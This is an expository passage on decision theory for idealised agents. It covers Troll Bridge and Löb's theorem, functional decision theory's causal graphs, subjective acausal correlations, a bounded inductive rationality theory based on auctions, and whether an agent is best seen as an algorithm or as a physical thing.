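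Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, shows that the chicken rule has a similar weakness. In the version with policy selection, the troll blew up the bridge whenever the agent crossed as an experiment. The original version needs no experiments, because the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being on the bridge when it blows up −10, and staying put 0. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff.

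Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose S has a proof and the agent crosses anyway. Given its code, it must also have proved that crossing gets it 0 or 10. Since it crosses, the axioms can prove that it crosses, so they imply two different payoffs and are inconsistent. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. This shows that S is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem S is provable, and the agent does not cross.

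Staying put is reasonable for this agent, because it acts only on proofs and can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. Demski objects to its reason for staying, that the bridge would certainly have blown up. The agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

An agent that weighs the risk using probabilities doesn't cross either. Suppose it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0 (the chicken rule again), and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If S is provable, the agent expects −10 from crossing, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the bridge would blow up. Löb's theorem again makes S provable, so the agent becomes certain that crossing is bad.

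The size of the loss makes no difference. The agent would still turn down a gain of 10 if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. Yet an agent that thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that its logic was inconsistent, and simply weighed the risk, would expect 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98 from crossing, even with the original loss of 10.

One reader thought the agent was sensible not to cross. The reader argued that to cross, it would have to have proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that its own logic was consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove that about itself. Demski replied by analogy that a chess player shouldn't reject a move just because making it would show she had gone mad, since she can't tell whether the move is mad until she has looked at what it leads to. This objection to the agent's reasoning seems right, but it doesn't explain how the agent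 should reason instead.

Another reader argued that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to an agent that can prove only finitely many things. Critch's bounded version of the theorem makes this argument less reassuring, but one would still have to check whether that version covers a particular agent.

Demski compares the puzzle to the smoking lesion, an imaginary case that is a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In it, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. The agent at the bridge likewise refuses to cross because crossing would be bad news about its logic. Both agents add the action to what they know and see what follows, as if they had observed the action rather than chosen it.

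Without the chicken rule, a spurious proof can lead the agent to turn down $10, but an agent that follows the rule won't cross a bridge that is almost certainly safe.

### Intervening on the output

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, which evaluates actions differently. It borrows a method that Judea Pearl developed for causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To find out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, we set it to that value, ignore whatever normally determines it, and recalculate only the variables downstream of it. A causal agent sets the node for its physical action, while a functional agent sets a node for the output of its decision function.

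In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this node to both the agent's action and Omega's prediction. The agent therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as an evidential agent and takes one box. In the prisoner's dilemma between two copies, changing the node changes both copies' choices, so the agent cooperates. In the smoking lesion case, no arrow runs from the node to the lesion, so the agent smokes.

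The method also handles the five-and-ten problem. Setting the output to 10 and following the arrow to U gives $10. A proof that the program actually outputs 5 doesn't change this, because the intervention overrides the calculation that leads to 5, much as Omega overrode the calculation of a digit in Nesov's puzzle. In the bridge problem, if the graph has no arrow from the agent's output to the consistency of arithmetic, the agent's probability that crossing is safe equals its probability that its axioms are consistent.

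Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives an example in which a choice is evidence about a fact it doesn't affect. The owner of an apartment complex receives a letter from an honest writer who is good at predicting people. The letter says that exactly one of two things is true: the building has termites, which would cost $1,000,000 to fix, or the writer predicted that the owner would send $1,000. An owner who follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying is evidence that the building has no termites. An owner who follows functional decision theory refuses, because her decision function affects what the writer predicts, and so whether she gets such a letter, but not whether the building has termites.

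The quality of the answers depends on the graph, which Yudkowsky and Soares assume someone supplies. Ideally, the agent would have a general operation for working out what would be likely if a given logical statement were true, such as how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Nobody knows how to define this operation. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider letting the agent imagine that it uses a different decision function. But Omega's prediction is about the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would have to imagine Omega treating that function as though it behaved like the other one, which raises the same problem again.

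Pearl explains how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say finding a similar method for graphs of logical dependence is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. According to Arbital, it is also unclear whether such graphs can represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places.

### What fixes the graph?

Even an agent with good credences would find it hard to read the graph off them. For example, a coin has landed tails under a cup, and someone guesses heads. If she had guessed tails, the coin would still have been tails. But we could also describe the situation with a variable for whether the guess matches the coin. She guessed wrong, so if we change her guess and hold the mismatch fixed, we conclude that the coin would have been heads.

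This is silly, but only because we know that guesses don't turn coins over. If the guess and the coin are independent and each is equally likely to be heads or tails, then the guess is also independent of whether the two match. So we have no reason from the probabilities alone to hold the coin fixed rather than the match.

An agent may have only probabilities to use when it reasons about logical facts. Suppose a logical inductor assigns probability 1/4 to each combination of the agent's output (a or b) and whether a distant digit of pi is even or odd. If the agent holds the digit fixed, its choice has no effect on pi. If it instead holds fixed whether its output matches the digit (a with even, b with odd), it will think that its choice determines whether the digit is even.

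*Operationalizing FDT* still aims to derive the graph from probabilities, by checking which facts are independent once others are known. This works better when the probabilities are less symmetrical. Suppose the guess and the coin are each heads with probability 0.6. The guess is still independent of the coin, but the probability of a match is now 0.6 after a guess of heads and 0.4 after a guess of tails. The same is true of the coin and the match. So the guess and the coin look like independent starting points, and the match looks like their result. The post acknowledges that different graphs can fit the same probabilities, but says real graphs should contain enough other facts to tell them apart.

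The agent may also know too much. Once it is certain of all the facts, their probabilities are all 0 or 1, and every fact is independent of every other. The post therefore suggests making the agent artificially ignorant. The agent could return to an earlier state of its own reasoning, erase certain arguments from its memory, or use a logical inductor's prices from an earlier day. This brings back the difficulty of choosing the right day, because prices early enough to leave the facts uncertain may also be too early to reflect how the facts depend on each other.

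Another of its proposals avoids this by comparing arguments rather than credences. Two facts are linked if the shortest argument for both together is shorter than the combined length of the shortest arguments for each. For example, most of the work of showing that 678 × 987 = 669,186 also goes into showing that 2 × 678 × 987 = 1,338,372. The arguments could be heuristic, like those a heuristic estimator would use, and two facts can be linked even if the agent already knows both. However, a reader pointed out that this measure can't represent negative dependence, because having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove. An agent in Newcomb's problem needs to know whether taking one box makes a full box more or less likely, and it can't learn that from the existence of a link.

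Even with a graph, the agent must decide what to do about facts it has already observed. Suppose the agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take it to town only if she predicts that it will pay her once they arrive. Being rescued is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. Once in town, the agent knows that she rescued it, although her decision depended on the agent's output. This problem doesn't arise with physical causes, because the agent can't have observed the effects of an action it hasn't taken yet. *Operationalizing FDT* proposes that the agent forget everything that depends on its output before it considers each option. Paying is then worth 999 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent pays.

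The post is less definite about whether the agent should also cut the arrows that lead into its output. Its test case is a logical version of the termite letter. Early in life, someone finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. If she cuts the incoming arrows, she keeps the $10, and if she leaves them in place, she burns it. But the case may be impossible, since it is hard to see how anyone could prove such a thing if dying didn't depend on burning the money.

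The full procedure in *Operationalizing FDT* begins with an intuitive guess at the graph, which the agent then checks against its credences and revises. The post says a proper formal theory would have to remove the guess. An agent that uses only this version of the theory also refuses to pay Omega on a logical coin, so it doesn't replace updatelessness about calculations.

### Are these correlations subjective?

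People may have expected too much of the logical graph. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski compares the search for the correct graph to trying to find the correct prior before writing down the axioms of probability. On the view he describes, an agent's beliefs about what its actions would lead to are subjective, and a theory only has to say which beliefs are coherent. One minimal requirement is that the beliefs be right about the action the agent actually takes. If the agent thinks crossing would yield 10, and it crosses, it must get 10.

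Demski thinks this is too permissive. He argues that if an agent's expectation for an action differs from its expectation conditional on taking that action, somebody can make a Dutch book against it. Requiring the two expectations to match would bring back conditioning, and with it Troll Bridge. He suggests that they should match in fact, but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other.

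Suppose that S has a proof in the bridge problem. The expectation conditional on crossing falls to −10, but the separate expectation that guides the agent's choice can stay at 10, so the agent crosses and gets 10. S being provable then no longer implies that S is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and S is never proved. Both expectations can therefore stay at 10, because they differ only if S has a proof. This solution is elegant, but Demski had not yet constructed an agent that works this way.

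Martín Soto applies a subjective view to correlations between agents. Suppose two allies are considering a small sacrifice, hoping that a distant agent will help them in return. They have no causal contact with it, so their choice matters only as evidence about what it does. One ally thinks there is a 90% probability that the distant agent helps if they make the sacrifice and a 30% probability if they don't. The other thinks the probability is nearly the same either way.

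They can't settle this by waiting to see what happens. They will either make the sacrifice or not, so they can test only one of the two figures, the 90% or the 30%. The other describes a case that is logically impossible.

Soto answers that people estimate such probabilities using general heuristics that they apply to many questions, rather than learning each probability separately. When a prediction fails, the heuristic behind it loses influence over all of those questions. The estimate for an action nobody takes therefore comes from heuristics that worked elsewhere. So he thinks the two allies should compare their heuristics instead of their final numbers. If each reasons like a logical inductor, they could combine the traders with the best records from both markets. Running all the traders in a single market from the start would be better still, but it would take more computation.

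On this view, the strength of acausal evidence depends on who is reasoning. Two logical inductors eventually agree on every provable statement, but they need not agree about what follows from an action that both know the program won't take. Such disagreement can change what agents do. For example, two near-copies in the prisoner's dilemma above can act differently because they disagree about how similar they are. One that puts the chance of a match at 90% cooperates, while one that puts it at 60% defects, because it expects only 1.2 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting.

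Soto admits that he might be wrong and that an objective standard might exist. He also notes that if the allies think long enough to predict the distant agent with certainty, their own choice is no longer evidence about it. In some cases, the only way to develop a good heuristic for comparing two options may be to see so many examples that one option is obviously false.

### Testing claims by acting on them

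*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses no probabilities for untaken actions. Its agent faces a long series of decisions and learns from hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tests a promise by following the recommendation.

In this construction, the hypotheses bid in an auction before every decision. Each bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore runs out of money, although a small regular allowance keeps giving it further chances.

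Their definition of rationality has two parts. First, the agent's reward estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the total reward from those tests falls further and further below the total predicted.

They illustrate the theory with a problem that logically omniscient agents can't solve. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. If an omniscient agent knows it will choose the first option, it also knows that the second is worth 1, so it should choose the second. If it knows it will choose the second, that option is worth 0, so it should choose the first. In both cases, acting on its belief about its choice makes that belief false.

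The bounded agent learns to take the 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent must eventually earn at least 0.5 on average. It gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, so it can reach that average only by taking the first almost every time, regardless of what the second would have given instead.

Similar reasoning applies to the earlier problems, as long as the agent faces them repeatedly and we rescale the payoffs. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10" always yields the payoff it promises, so the agent learns to take the $10. A claim that the $10 is worthless can't prevent this, because low promises don't win auctions. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that their agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Two exact copies in the prisoner's dilemma learn to cooperate, because each gets 2 when it does.

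The theory predicts less about agents that aren't copies. Two of them could settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each an average payoff of more than 1, the amount it can guarantee itself by defecting. Cooperation is one possibility, but the theory doesn't imply that they will cooperate.

They considered pairing a logical inductor with ordinary expected utility, but this has the same problem with untaken actions. Random experiments would fix it, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require an agent to randomise. In their auction, every choice is also a test, so the agent has no separate experiments.

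All of these results hold only in the limit. They guarantee nothing about any single decision, and under the theory, a choice's value is only its immediate reward. An agent that must keep testing high promises is also badly suited to irreversible choices. Demski makes this point about forced exploration in general, since an agent that eventually tries everything will eventually press a button that destroys the world. For such a button, the agent would need a reliable belief about an action it has never taken, which testing can't provide.

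### Is the agent an algorithm or a physical thing?

How much an agent's choice reveals also depends on what the agent takes itself to be. Wei Dai thinks of an agent as an algorithm, because he sees no other way to make decision theory precise. An AI that knows its own source code can define the consequences of an action as whatever follows logically from "this code outputs that action". He doubts that a physical object could do anything similar, since even a superintelligence couldn't know every physical detail of itself. He also cites Max Tegmark's hypothesis that the universe is a mathematical structure as an influence.

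Dai's argument works best for programs. He acknowledges that he doesn't know how to apply the theory to people, who don't know their own source code, and says this makes him somewhat suspicious of the algorithmic view.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends the physicalist view, doesn't think decisions need such a precise definition. He can ask what to expect if his brain goes through the process he calls "deciding to do X", given everything else he knows. People can reason with the concept of a decision even if it is vague. He regards algorithms as abstractions for describing physical processes, so he sees no reason to identify himself with one.

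Many people think they should cooperate with an exact copy, and some take this as support for the algorithmic view. DiGiovanni shares the intuition but points out that a physicalist can explain it just as well. Two physically identical brains in identical rooms will almost certainly do the same thing, so an evidential agent that regards itself as one of those brains has strong reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares say they take no position on what computations are, so someone could use a node for a function's output without believing she is that function.

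One participant in the discussion argued that an infinite universe must contain exact physical copies of a person, and that it makes sense to treat them all as one agent. DiGiovanni replied that a copy of him is still not him. He added that the controversial uses of the algorithmic view concern copies that no physical process ever runs, rather than physical copies.

The two views lead to different decisions in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A physicalist evidential agent that sees the million takes both boxes, unless it committed beforehand to taking only one. An agent that identifies with its algorithm can still ask what Omega would predict if the algorithm left the $1,000 behind.

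Some people use the same idea to argue that an agent shouldn't update on a digit of pi, because the agent's algorithm also appears in the case where the digit is different. DiGiovanni finds this bizarre. He thinks an agent's choice can be evidence about a distant copy of itself, but not about a copy in a world where arithmetic is different, because no such world exists.
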